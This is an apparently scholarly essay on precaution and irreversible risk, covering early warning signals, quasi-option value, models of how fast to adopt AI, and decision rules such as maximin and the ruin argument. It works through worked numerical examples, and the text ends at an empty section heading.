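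Researchers can also sometimes get evidence without running the dangerous experiment. Before the first atomic explosion, some physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Testing this directly would have meant setting off the bomb, so they calculated instead and concluded that the air would not burn. More recently, people have worried that particle accelerators might create something that would destroy the planet. Bostrom takes some reassurance from the fact that cosmic rays produce far more energetic collisions in nature, though he adds that energy may not be the only thing that matters. The cosmic rays are better evidence than the calculation was, because they involve actual collisions rather than only a theory.

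### Research that adds to the uncertainty

Further study may also increase uncertainty. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a paper on nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) criticise the precautionary principle for implying that more research would remove the uncertainty. They argue that learning more about a complex system can leave a decision-maker less certain, because researchers find hidden complications and realise that they never understood the system as well as they thought.

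Suppose the solvent is trichloroethylene, once a common degreaser. While studying how fast it moves, the geologists discover that soil bacteria are turning some of it into vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. They now have to track two chemicals that move at different speeds, so they postpone their report from year 9 to year 13.

If people have listed all the possibilities, new information can't make them less certain on average. Suppose the council sees a 10 per cent chance that the solvent is heading for the wells, and orders a test that gives the correct answer nine times out of ten in either case. There is an 82 per cent chance that the test finds nothing, which leaves the council almost 99 per cent sure that the wells are safe. There is an 18 per cent chance that it finds something, which lowers the council's confidence that the wells are safe from 90 per cent to 50. That makes the council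 less certain, but it is the less likely result, and on average the test reduces uncertainty. The discovery of vinyl chloride is different because nobody had listed it as a possibility. Dupuy and Grinbaum's claim is most plausible for discoveries like that.

They give two reasons why complex systems are so hard to forecast. First, such systems can have tipping points, at which they abruptly fall into a quite different state. Far from a tipping point, people can treat the system carelessly without serious consequences, which is how humanity managed to ignore its effects on the environment for centuries. A long record of safety may therefore show only that the system has not yet reached its tipping point. Second, people react to forecasts. If the town believes the geologists and builds the barrier, the solvent never arrives. The mature evidence that would have proved the geologists right may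 then never exist, and a sceptic can say that there was never any danger.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also see a difficulty in timing a warning, since people don't believe it if it comes too early and can't change the outcome if it comes too late. They recommend that society keep revising a picture of the future that is catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them act. This advice is risky because if the townspeople found out that the geologists had chosen a forecast partly for its effect on them, they would have good reason to ignore the next one.

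The possibility that research will increase uncertainty counts against waiting until a fixed year on the assumption that the evidence will be mature by then. It does not by itself favour early action, since the barrier's designers may also know less than they think.

### Early warning signals

A reliable sign that a threshold was near would let people act without fully understanding the danger. Scheffer and colleagues reported that tipping points are extremely difficult to predict, but that work in several fields suggested a wide class of systems share warning signals.

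The main idea is *critical slowing down*. When a storm stirs up the mud in a healthy lake, the water soon clears. As the lake approaches its tipping point, the processes that restore it weaken, and the water takes longer to clear after each storm. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the standard mathematics. Small disturbances die away at a rate |λ|, so the typical recovery time is 1/|λ|. As the system approaches the tipping point, λ approaches zero and the recovery time grows without limit.

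This should leave traces in a lake's records. Suppose that a fraction *a* of each year's disturbance remains the following year, and that the weather adds a new random disturbance every year. The correlation between one year and the next is then *a*, and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance that used to halve in one year takes more than six years to halve, and the variance roughly quadruples. An observer could in principle notice both changes without knowing the lake's chemistry. This is especially useful because, as *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes, many ecological systems have no specific model.

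Some tests have been encouraging. *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) reports slowing down before ancient climate shifts. But it used records known to end in a shift, which can't show how often slowing down occurs without one. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually added top predators to a whole lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. They saw warning signals more than a year before the change was complete, but the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared.

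A year's notice is useful only if a response can take effect within a year. Contamin and Ellison simulated a lake, using figures from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, to find out how much notice its managers would need. The managers needed at least 20 years' notice to bring the chance of a shift in the lake's state below 5 per cent, even if they could act quickly and forcefully. The notice they needed grew exponentially as their response slowed. Random variation in the lake also made every warning signal harder to detect.

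In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) reach a similar conclusion from a model of a fishery and advise against waiting for visible damage before acting. In their simulations, the indicators rose strongly only once the shift had begun, which was often too late. According to Environmental Research Web (2009), a news site, they found that if building along the shore was causing the shift, people would have to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years beforehand. To meet the lead-time condition, an alarm must therefore go off while the signal is still weak, and an alarm that sensitive will also go off when nothing is wrong.

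In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) classified the changes in long plankton records from nine lakes, then tested whether various indicators could identify which records were approaching a true tipping point. Most did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model, applied to yearly data, flagged 88 per cent of the records that were approaching a tipping point, but it also flagged 94 per cent of those that weren't. If one lake in ten is really in danger, an alarm from this model is right about 9 per cent of the time, so it is of no use to a lake manager. When the researchers scaled the model's training data, the false-alarm rate fell to 3 per cent, but the model missed 92 per cent of the real transitions.

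O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the more sensitive version could have merit if missing a transition is worse than intervening unnecessarily. But that version warns of a transition in nearly every lake, so a manager who acted on its warnings would intervene almost everywhere, and could do that without the model.

Some abrupt changes happen without critical slowing down, so better statistics would solve only part of the problem. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list cases in which a random shock pushes a system into a different state, or conditions change faster than the system can adjust. Slowing down can also precede a change that isn't catastrophic. Even a correct signal shows only that a system is losing stability, not when it will change or what it will become. Releasing a new organism is much more like a sudden shock than a slow approach to a tipping point, so it would be unwise to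 rely on critical slowing down to warn of the effects.

Biggs and colleagues ask for research into the levels at which an indicator becomes dangerous, and for policy processes that let society respond faster. The second may be easier to achieve in some places. In Contamin and Ellison's model, a lake polluted by a factory pipe recovers fairly soon after someone closes the pipe, but farmland goes on releasing phosphorus long after farmers stop adding fertiliser. A late warning can therefore be enough to save the lake polluted by the pipe, but managers of a lake surrounded by farms have to act before much of a signal appears.

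## What it is worth to keep a choice open

The lead-time condition shows whether waiting for evidence can work, but not whether the evidence is worth what people give up while they wait. In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher, in a paper on environmental preservation, and Claude Henry, in one on investment, published models for comparing the two. They concluded that someone who expects to learn more should give extra weight to whichever action leaves other choices open.

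### A decision in two periods

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. The owner of a piece of land can preserve or develop it in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The owner doesn't know at the start what development or preservation will be worth in the second period, but will know by the time that period begins. The owner wants the highest average return, regardless of risk.

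The same model fits any step that nobody can undo. Suppose a company offers an island country a soil bacterium that supplies wheat with nitrogen from the air, so that farmers need less fertiliser. Nobody can get it out of the soil afterwards. It would save the country 10 million over the first five years. If it is harmless, it will save another 50 million after that, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it will slowly ruin the soil, at a loss of 100 million. The national laboratory is testing soil samples and will know which by the end of the fifth year. (To keep the arithmetic simple, a million later counts for as much as a million now.)

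If the government releases the bacterium today, it can expect 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30 million. If it waits for the laboratory's result, it gives up the first 10 million but can avoid releasing the bacterium unless the laboratory clears it, which is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 million on average. So it should wait, even though releasing the bacterium today would be profitable on average.

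A government that forgot about the laboratory would wrongly release the bacterium at once. It would assume that after five years it would face the same gamble as today, so it would value waiting at 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 million. It would value immediate release at 30 million, because that adds the first 10 million. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake by replacing an uncertain future with its average.

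### Quasi-option value

Holding back is worth 40 million to a government that expects to learn and 20 million to one that doesn't. The difference of 20 million is the *quasi-option value*, the expected gain from being able to use later information because nobody took an irreversible step earlier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes it as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. As a formula,

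quasi-option value = E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where *B*₀ is the later benefit without the bacterium, *B*₁ the later benefit with it, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what the government gets on average if it learns the truth and then chooses. The second is what it gets if it has to choose on the averages alone. Here *B*₀ is always zero, so the first term is 40 and the second is 20.

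The quasi-option value can't be negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if no laboratory result would change the decision. If the worst possibility were that the bacterium saves only 5 million instead of 50, the government would release it whatever the tests showed, so it would gain nothing by waiting for them. In the original example, the whole 20 million comes from the one case in five where the tests prevent a loss of 100 million.

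Holding back can be the wrong choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) argue that the economist Myrick Freeman confused this value with the overall advantage of preservation, which can be negative. Suppose the bacterium would save 25 million in the first five years instead of 10 million. Releasing it now would be worth 45 million and holding back still 40 million, so the government should release it, even though the quasi-option value is still 20 million. Arrow and Fisher had already written in 1974 that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

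Fisher and Hanemann treat the quasi-option value as a tax that corrects the forgetful government's mistake. If that government subtracts 20 million from the value of an immediate release, it compares 10 million for release with 20 million for waiting, and correctly holds back. But a government that compares 30 million with 40 million has already taken the tests into account, and adding the 20 million would count them twice. Opponents of a technology sometimes argue that the option value of waiting should be added to an ordinary assessment of costs and benefits, which is correct only if that assessment left out future learning.

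The quasi-option value also differs from the most the government should be willing to pay for the tests. The government can expect 40 million with the tests, compared with 30 million if it releases the bacterium today without them, so the tests are worth at most 10 million.

Economists who study business investment use a closely related idea, the value of being able to postpone. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck describe a firm that can build a widget factory for 1,600. A widget sells for 200 this year and, from next year, will sell permanently for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now brings an expected profit of 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected 773 in today's money, so the right to postpone is worth 173. Fisher argues that this value is the same as quasi-option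 value. Both depend on learning before committing, but they needn't be equal. In the bacterium example, being able to postpone the release raises the country's prospects from 30 to 40 million, so the investor's measure gives 10 million, while the quasi-option value is 20 million. The difference is the 10 million the country loses by postponing. An estimate of "option value" is therefore hard to use unless its author explains which measure it is.

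### Changing one assumption at a time

The answer in the example depends on several assumptions, including that the release is permanent. Suppose the company sells a strain that dies unless farmers feed it every spring. The government can then release it now, save 10 million, and tell farmers to stop feeding it if the tests go badly. That is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 50 million, which is better than holding back.

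Most real steps lie between these extremes. If withdrawing the strain would still leave damage of *L* million, releasing it now is worth 50 − 0.2*L*, which is more than 40 if *L* is below 50. The government can therefore go ahead if it can prevent more than half of the original loss by withdrawing the strain.

Besides shortening the lead time, preparation can make an immediate release worthwhile. If trained crews could restore enough of the soil to cut the loss from 100 million to 40 million, releasing even the permanent strain would be worth 42 million. The government should then prepare and release if the preparation costs less than 2 million.

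Now suppose the tests settle the matter with probability *p* and otherwise leave the government where it started. Holding back is then worth 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*), or 20 + 20*p*, which exceeds 30 only if *p* is above 0.5. If the tests have no chance of settling it, holding back costs the country 10 million. In the forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) gives the general rule that delay can be better only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to have become more beneficial.

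The opportunity may also disappear while the government waits, if the company goes bankrupt and its cultures die. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth 40(1 − *q*), which exceeds 30 only if *q* is below 0.25.

Two problems that are each tolerable alone can together make it wrong to wait, so these conditions need to be checked together. Suppose the tests have an 80 per cent chance of settling the matter and the company has a 20 per cent chance of going bankrupt. With only one of these problems, the government should still wait. With both, waiting is worth (20 + 20 × 0.8) × 0.8, or 28.8 million, and the government should release the bacterium today.

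The chance of harm matters as well. If that chance is *h*, the release is worth 60 − 150*h* and holding back is worth 50 − 50*h*, so holding back is better whenever *h* is above 10 per cent. The government only needs to know whether *h* is above 10 per cent. If experts can't agree even on that, the government can't use this method to decide.

### When the safeguard is the irreversible step

In the model, irreversibility favours delaying whichever step is irreversible, whether or not that step is the dangerous one. Suppose farmers are already using the strain that needs feeding, and the government is considering a ban. Farmers could stop using the strain at any time, but the ban would be permanent because the company would close and destroy its cultures. Letting them continue is worth 50 million to a government that will learn from the tests and 30 million to one that won't. The quasi-option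 value is again 20 million, but it now counts against the ban.

Few safeguards are as final as this ban, but many involve sunk costs, as a power company's scrubbers do. Suppose farmers have already spread the permanent strain, and the government can spend 15 million on a plant that makes an antidote and prevents the whole loss of 100 million. If it builds the plant today, it prevents an expected loss of 20 million, for an expected gain of 5 million. If it waits for the tests and builds only if they find harm, its expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 15), or 17 million. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government would build today because that is better than never building, even though waiting for the tests is worth 12 million more.

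This is the strongest economic argument for delaying a safeguard, but it holds only if the government can still build the plant in time after the tests, and if the cost is sunk. If the lead time is too long, the government should build now and take the 5 million. If another country would buy an unneeded plant at full price, building today would cost only 3 million on average and bring a net 17 million, the same as waiting. Governments can therefore act earlier if they rent equipment or choose equipment that others could use.

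Sunstein accepts in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that precautions can cause irreversible losses, so he doesn't advise buying options at any price. When both the harm and the safeguard are irreversible, a temporary measure may be the best choice. In the example, a permanent ban on the original bacterium is worth nothing, an immediate release is worth 30 million, and a five-year moratorium that keeps the cultures alive is worth 40 million.

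The benefits that people miss during a moratorium are also lost permanently. If the product were a vaccine, some people would die before the government approved it. These losses count against waiting, but they are separate from the quasi-option value because they don't take away any later choice. They can easily be large enough to make waiting worse than releasing the product now. In the original example, the government should release the bacterium today if its benefits in the first five years exceed 20 million.

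A moratorium can also remove later choices. Engineers may leave the field, or investors may decide that the government will never lift the ban. Either makes it more likely that the technology will be lost, as does the risk that the company goes bankrupt. People who propose a temporary pause are assuming that development can resume once it ends.

### Where the result fails

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein showed that expecting to learn more is not always a reason to be more careful now. Exceptions arise when the decision is about how much to do, not just whether to act. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some results for an all-or-nothing choice need changing when a developer can choose how much to develop.

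Suppose a town discharges phosphorus into a lake, and nobody can remove it afterwards. The lake will turn murky for good if the total over two decades passes a limit, which is equally likely to be 6 or 10 tonnes. The town won't risk passing it. Each extra tonne discharged in a decade is worth less to the town than the one before, since factories first cut the discharges that are cheapest to stop. If the town will never learn the limit, it should discharge no more than 6 tonnes in total, 3 in each decade.

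Now suppose that ecologists will discover the limit before the second decade. The town can discharge up to 6 tonnes in the first decade without passing the limit, because it can still stop if the limit turns out to be 6. If the value of a further tonne falls at a steady rate, the best choice is 4 tonnes in the first decade, followed by either 2 or 6, depending on the limit. The town discharges more now because it expects to learn the limit, even though the discharge is irreversible. If the limit is 6, it can make up for the fourth tonne by discharging less later.

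Epstein's condition concerns how one more unit of the first step changes the value of the best result people can achieve later, given what they then believe. The prospect of learning favours a smaller first step if learning lowers this change on average, and a larger one if learning raises it. Learning raises it in the lake example because, with learning, an extra tonne now reduces that value by less.

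Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, applied this to the precautionary principle. In their model, people consume something now that may harm them later, and learn more about the harm before choosing how much to consume next. For a widely used family of preferences, they found that the prospect of better science justifies consuming less now if and only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion here is how strongly people dislike a gamble, and prudence is how strongly a riskier future makes them want to set something aside. If *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction that someone gets from consuming *c*, the condition is

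−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′).

Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is a constant, γ. Prudence is then (γ + 1)/*c* and absolute risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Many estimates of γ are above 1. For people with such a γ, expecting better science would be a reason to consume more now, because the knowledge will make their future safer and they will need less protection against risk. This is the effect of learning alone. The possibility that they will later want to reverse the pollution and be unable to is still a reason to consume less.

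The important question is often whether people might later want to reverse a choice. In the 1990s, the economist Charles Kolstad argued that the persistence of greenhouse gases in the air affects how much to emit now only if people may later learn something that makes them wish they could emit less than zero. Otherwise, they can correct for emitting too much by cutting back later. In that case, the irreversibility of investments in cleaner equipment may matter more, and it favours delay.

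These exceptions weaken the case for early restraint when harm builds up slowly and people have plenty of room to cut back later. They matter little when a single step crosses the threshold, because no later restraint can make up for releasing the permanent bacterium. Advocates of early restraint should therefore explain why cutting back later would not be enough.

### Learning from use

The laboratory in the example learns the truth whether or not anybody uses the bacterium. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In their other case, dependent learning, people get the information only by using the technology or resource. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They thought learning about environmental damage was usually independent, because biologists can study a forest's plants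 without anyone cutting the forest down.

Suppose the laboratory can't do its tests, and only treated fields will show whether the bacterium is harmful. Holding back then reveals nothing and is worth 20 million, less than the 30 million from releasing the bacterium everywhere. The government could instead try the bacterium on a small island with a tenth of the country's wheat land. The trial brings in 1 million in the first five years. If the bacterium is harmless, the government then releases it everywhere and gains 50 million. If it is harmful, the country loses only the island's soil, at a cost of 10 million. The trial is worth 1 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 39 million, nearly as much as holding back with a perfect laboratory.

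This result assumes that the bacterium stays on the small island. If a harmful bacterium had a chance *e* of blowing across to the rest of the country, where it would cause the full loss, the trial would be worth 39 − 18*e*. The trial would still be better than an immediate release if *e* were below 0.5, but that would be hard to achieve with a living thing that spreads on the wind. MichaelA recommends pilots partly because they can be easier to reverse than the full action, which needs checking in each case.

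The trial must also be large enough to show whether the bacterium is dangerous. Fisher and Hanemann warn that the best policy depends on how much development it takes to produce the information. Suppose the early damage is so faint that the chance of noticing it equals the share of land treated. A trial on a tenth of the land then has a 90 per cent chance of missing a real danger, and if it does, the government will release the bacterium everywhere. A trial on a share *x* of the land is worth 20 + 30*x* − 20*x*² million. A trial on a tenth is worth 22.8 million, less than releasing the bacterium everywhere immediately. The best trial covers three-quarters of the land and is worth 31.25 million.

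"Start small" is therefore good advice only when a small trial can teach a lot. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In his model, a pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills the company gains are worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and his model concerns a company's profits, not harm to other people.

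### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Two recent models apply these ideas to the question of how fast a society should adopt a technology like advanced AI. Their conclusions differ, largely because their assumptions about learning differ.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after the models were found to harm learning. As long as no disaster happens, people gradually become more confident that none will, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many industries have adopted the technology.

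Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and typically speeding up later. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that an affected industry can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, it should take almost 60.

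In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can call for slower adoption, for two reasons. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so an industry that can't switch back suffers more each year. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, and a short delay loses only a small part of them. The closer the growth rate is to the discount rate, the more a permanent mistake outweighs everything else. At their discount rate of 4 per cent a year, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent annually adds up to about 71, while one that grows by 3.8 per cent adds up to 500. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement calls for faster adoption instead.

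Private companies would adopt the technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each industry could correct both problems. Where a government can't set such taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

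*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so a society that doesn't use it learns nothing. If society can later withdraw the technology, it may do best to adopt it fully even when it expects a loss at first. Suppose a technology earns 1 a year, has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, and does 3 of damage a year if it is. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first year but reveals whether the technology is harmful. Continuing only if it is harmless is worth 0.6 on average in the second year, which more than makes up for the loss.

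Gans finds that when a technology cannot be withdrawn, the prospect of learning whether it is harmful leads optimists to adopt it more slowly and pessimists to adopt it faster. The bacterium example shows both effects when the chance of noticing harm equals the share of land treated. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, a government that could never learn would treat all the land at once, while one that can learn should treat three-quarters. With a 42 per cent chance of harm, a government that could never learn would treat none, while one that can learn should treat about 62 per cent, for an expected gain of about 3 million.

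Gans calls learning that comes with time alone "lab learning", and he shows that Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on it. If people can't withdraw the technology, lab learning means they should adopt it no faster than they would if they could not learn. If they can withdraw it, lab learning doesn't change how much they should adopt at first.

Neither assumption fits every harm. Regulators test drugs and building materials before people use them widely, and Gans accepts that such testing can work for AI in those fields, but he doubts that it works as well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short school trial of AI might show pupils losing motivation but miss the benefits of personal tuition that appear later. Acemoglu and Lensman had already argued that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they also suggest that future research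 should consider experiments in a few industries. Their growing confidence during years without visible harm makes sense only for harms that would have appeared by then. If a harm appears only after most of the economy has adopted the technology, 20 years of limited use without visible harm are weak evidence of safety.

Learning about a harm through use helps only if people can act on what they learn. In Gans's reversible case, they stop using the technology as soon as they discover the harm. In a column for Business & Finance, he recalls the engineer Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and Freon, a CFC refrigerant. Governments eventually banned both, but only after decades of use. A technology that takes that long to withdraw is effectively irreversible for much of the harm it does, which weakens the case for adopting it quickly in order to learn.

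## What a bare possibility of irreversible harm can justify

In the bacterium example, the government only had to judge whether the chance of harm was above 10 per cent. Sometimes nobody can make even that kind of judgement. Suppose a laboratory has engineered a fungus that kills locusts and spreads from swarm to swarm on its own. It would save farmers 2 billion in crops and pesticides over the coming decades. One entomologist objects that related fungi have sometimes switched hosts. If this one switched to bees, nobody could recall it, and it could spread round the world and destroy them, at a cost of 200 billion. Her colleagues all admit that they can only guess at the chance, and their guesses run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20.

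Philosophers and risk analysts have proposed at least four rules for such a decision.

### Expected value with rough numbers

The government could use the guesses. If *p* is the chance that the fungus switches to bees, releasing it is worth 2 − 200*p* billion on average, which is positive when *p* is below 1 per cent.

This works well when all the guesses fall on the same side of the break-even point. It can also be cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that expected utility already includes precaution, because a ruinous loss can count for more than its monetary cost.

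But the entomologists' guesses fall on both sides of 1 per cent, so the answer depends on how the government combines them. The midpoint of their range is about 2.5 per cent, at which the release is worth −3 billion. The geometric mean, which counts a guess ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors, is about 0.22 per cent, at which the release is worth about 1.6 billion.

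The philosopher Greg Bognar would combine expected utility with the *principle of indifference*, which treats all outcomes as equally likely when nobody has reliable information about their probabilities. If the only outcomes listed are that the fungus switches to bees or that it doesn't, the principle gives a 50 per cent chance of a switch. Adding a switch to beetles as a separate outcome lowers the chance of a switch to bees to one in three, and listing more than a hundred outcomes lowers it below the break-even point, even though nothing about the fungus has changed. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, calls this kind of reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats an unfamiliar danger as if it were a casino game with known odds.

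### Priority for the bad prognosis

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), proposed that people give "greater heed" to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he thought people needed such a rule precisely because the likelihood and size of a harm are uncertain.

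Jonas's rule is most convincing when the two forecasts are equally well supported and only one of the possible mistakes can be corrected. If the government wrongly believes the pessimists, a later government can still take the fungus out of the freezer and release it, but no later government can bring back the bees if this one wrongly believes the optimists. Jonas cared above all about the survival of humanity, because every other human good depends on it.

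As Turner and Hartzell complain, he didn't say how much more heed to give. If the government multiplies its best guess at the chance of disaster by two, it should release the fungus only when that guess is below 0.5 per cent. If it multiplies by ten, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The rule gives no reason to choose one multiplier over another.

Critics also fear that people who systematically discount good news will come to hold false beliefs. The usual reply is to separate what scientists believe from what regulators do. Toxicologists usually divide the dose that laboratory animals tolerate by 100 to set a limit for humans, without believing that humans are 100 times as sensitive. This seems the best way to read Jonas, but it makes his rule a safety margin whose size somebody still has to choose.

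The rule's political implications are more troubling. Jonas wondered whether averting ecological disaster might require tyranny, or a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood told for the public good. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen 2014) defends him against the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that he meant these passages to frighten people into changing voluntarily, before change was forced on them. If so, his readers have as much reason for distrust as the townspeople had with Dupuy and Grinbaum's chosen forecast. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas also says it is unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because a prophecy of doom is meant to prevent what it predicts.

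### Maximin within limits

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. The rule is absurd if applied to every choice. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, however unlikely that loss is.

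In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin with conditions that he takes from John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice. It applies only if:

- nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
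- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The fungus can meet all four conditions. If farmers already control locusts well enough with sprays, holding back guarantees an acceptable result. Another 2 billion would be welcome, but nobody's life depends on it. Gardiner compares this kind of caution to buying insurance.

The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. A farmer who loses his crop to locusts every few years cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, while an official in the capital may not. Bognar also argues that expected utility with the principle of indifference gives the same answers wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, which would make Gardiner's rule unnecessary. But the answer Bognar's method gives depends on the list of outcomes, so it is a poor replacement. *There is no core to precaution*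 objects to Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that no single decision rule can capture the many ways people exercise caution.

Maximin can also count against a remedy. Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary, or may fail, and it will harm animals that drink the water. He scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result is then −12, whereas a treated lake may still die, for a total of −17. *Minimax regret*, which compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances, favours treatment, because treating the lake can turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse than treating it. Hansson considers maximin the more precautionary of the two, but most advocates of early action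 are not arguing for a rule that leaves a dying lake untreated because the treatment might fail.

A milder rule uses the guesses without averaging them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is *ambiguity aversion*, under which people who can't give precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is *risk avoidance*, under which people give worse outcomes more weight even when they know the odds. An ambiguity-averse government would take the highest guess, 5 per cent, value the release at −8 billion and hold back. If research then lowered the highest guess to 0.5 per cent, the government would release the fungus, whereas one strictly following maximin would still refuse. Responding to research in this way is an advantage when evidence can improve, though the government still has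 to decide whose highest guess to take seriously.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reject weighing risks against benefits for one class of harms. They call an irrecoverable loss *ruin*, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't keep betting. If an action might cause severe harm that spreads through an entire system, they would forbid it until its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe.

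One argument for precaution is that small risks of irreversible harm add up when they are repeated. If humanity takes a 0.1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable loss every year, its chance of surviving one year is 0.999, but its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000 years it is below 1 per cent. The argument is strongest against accepting such risks routinely. A government that approves one every year, each time on the grounds that 0.1 per cent is negligible, will probably cause an unrecoverable loss within a thousand years.

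None of this makes a single 0.1 per cent risk intolerable, since someone who takes it once and stops has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving. Taleb and colleagues reply that if one such risk is reasonable, then so is the next. But a government can limit the total risk from all its approvals. If it will accept a total of 1 per cent, it can approve about ten releases at 0.1 per cent each and refuse any more. Ruin is also not certain if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. If that risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every year, the total over all time is less than 0.2 per cent.

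It can be hard to tell whether a risk is taken once or many times. If the fungus could switch to bees only in the first weeks, while it is adapting to the wild, one release is one exposure. If it could mutate to do so in any year, one release may be a thousand exposures, and the 37 per cent applies after all. The entomologists should therefore be asked how likely a switch is over the whole time the fungus will survive, because a small yearly chance may add up to a large one.

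Taleb and colleagues also argue that a harm lasting forever is infinite, so even a minute chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. By that reasoning, we should give up any finite benefit to prevent the extinction of an obscure beetle, which also lasts forever, but few people would. And if holding back has even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to ruin, its expected harm is also infinite, so comparing expected harms can't show which option is better.

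Their argument about uncertainty is better. Suppose a sea wall is 10 metres high and engineers expect the worst flood to reach 6 metres. If their errors follow a bell curve and are typically about 1 metre, the chance of the water coming over the wall is roughly 1 in 30,000. If the typical error is 2 metres, the chance is about 1 in 44. Distrust of the engineers' model is therefore a reason to raise the wall, although people often cite distrust of climate models as a reason to do nothing.

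Taleb and colleagues confine their rule to harm that can spread. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary costs and benefits, because the damage from an accident stays local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because these can cross with wild plants. They believe that scientists can study how a system is connected to tell whether a harm could spread, without estimating a probability. Such a study can show how far a harm would reach, but not whether there would be any harm, since a gene can spread through every field in the world without damaging any of them.

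### Manson's objection

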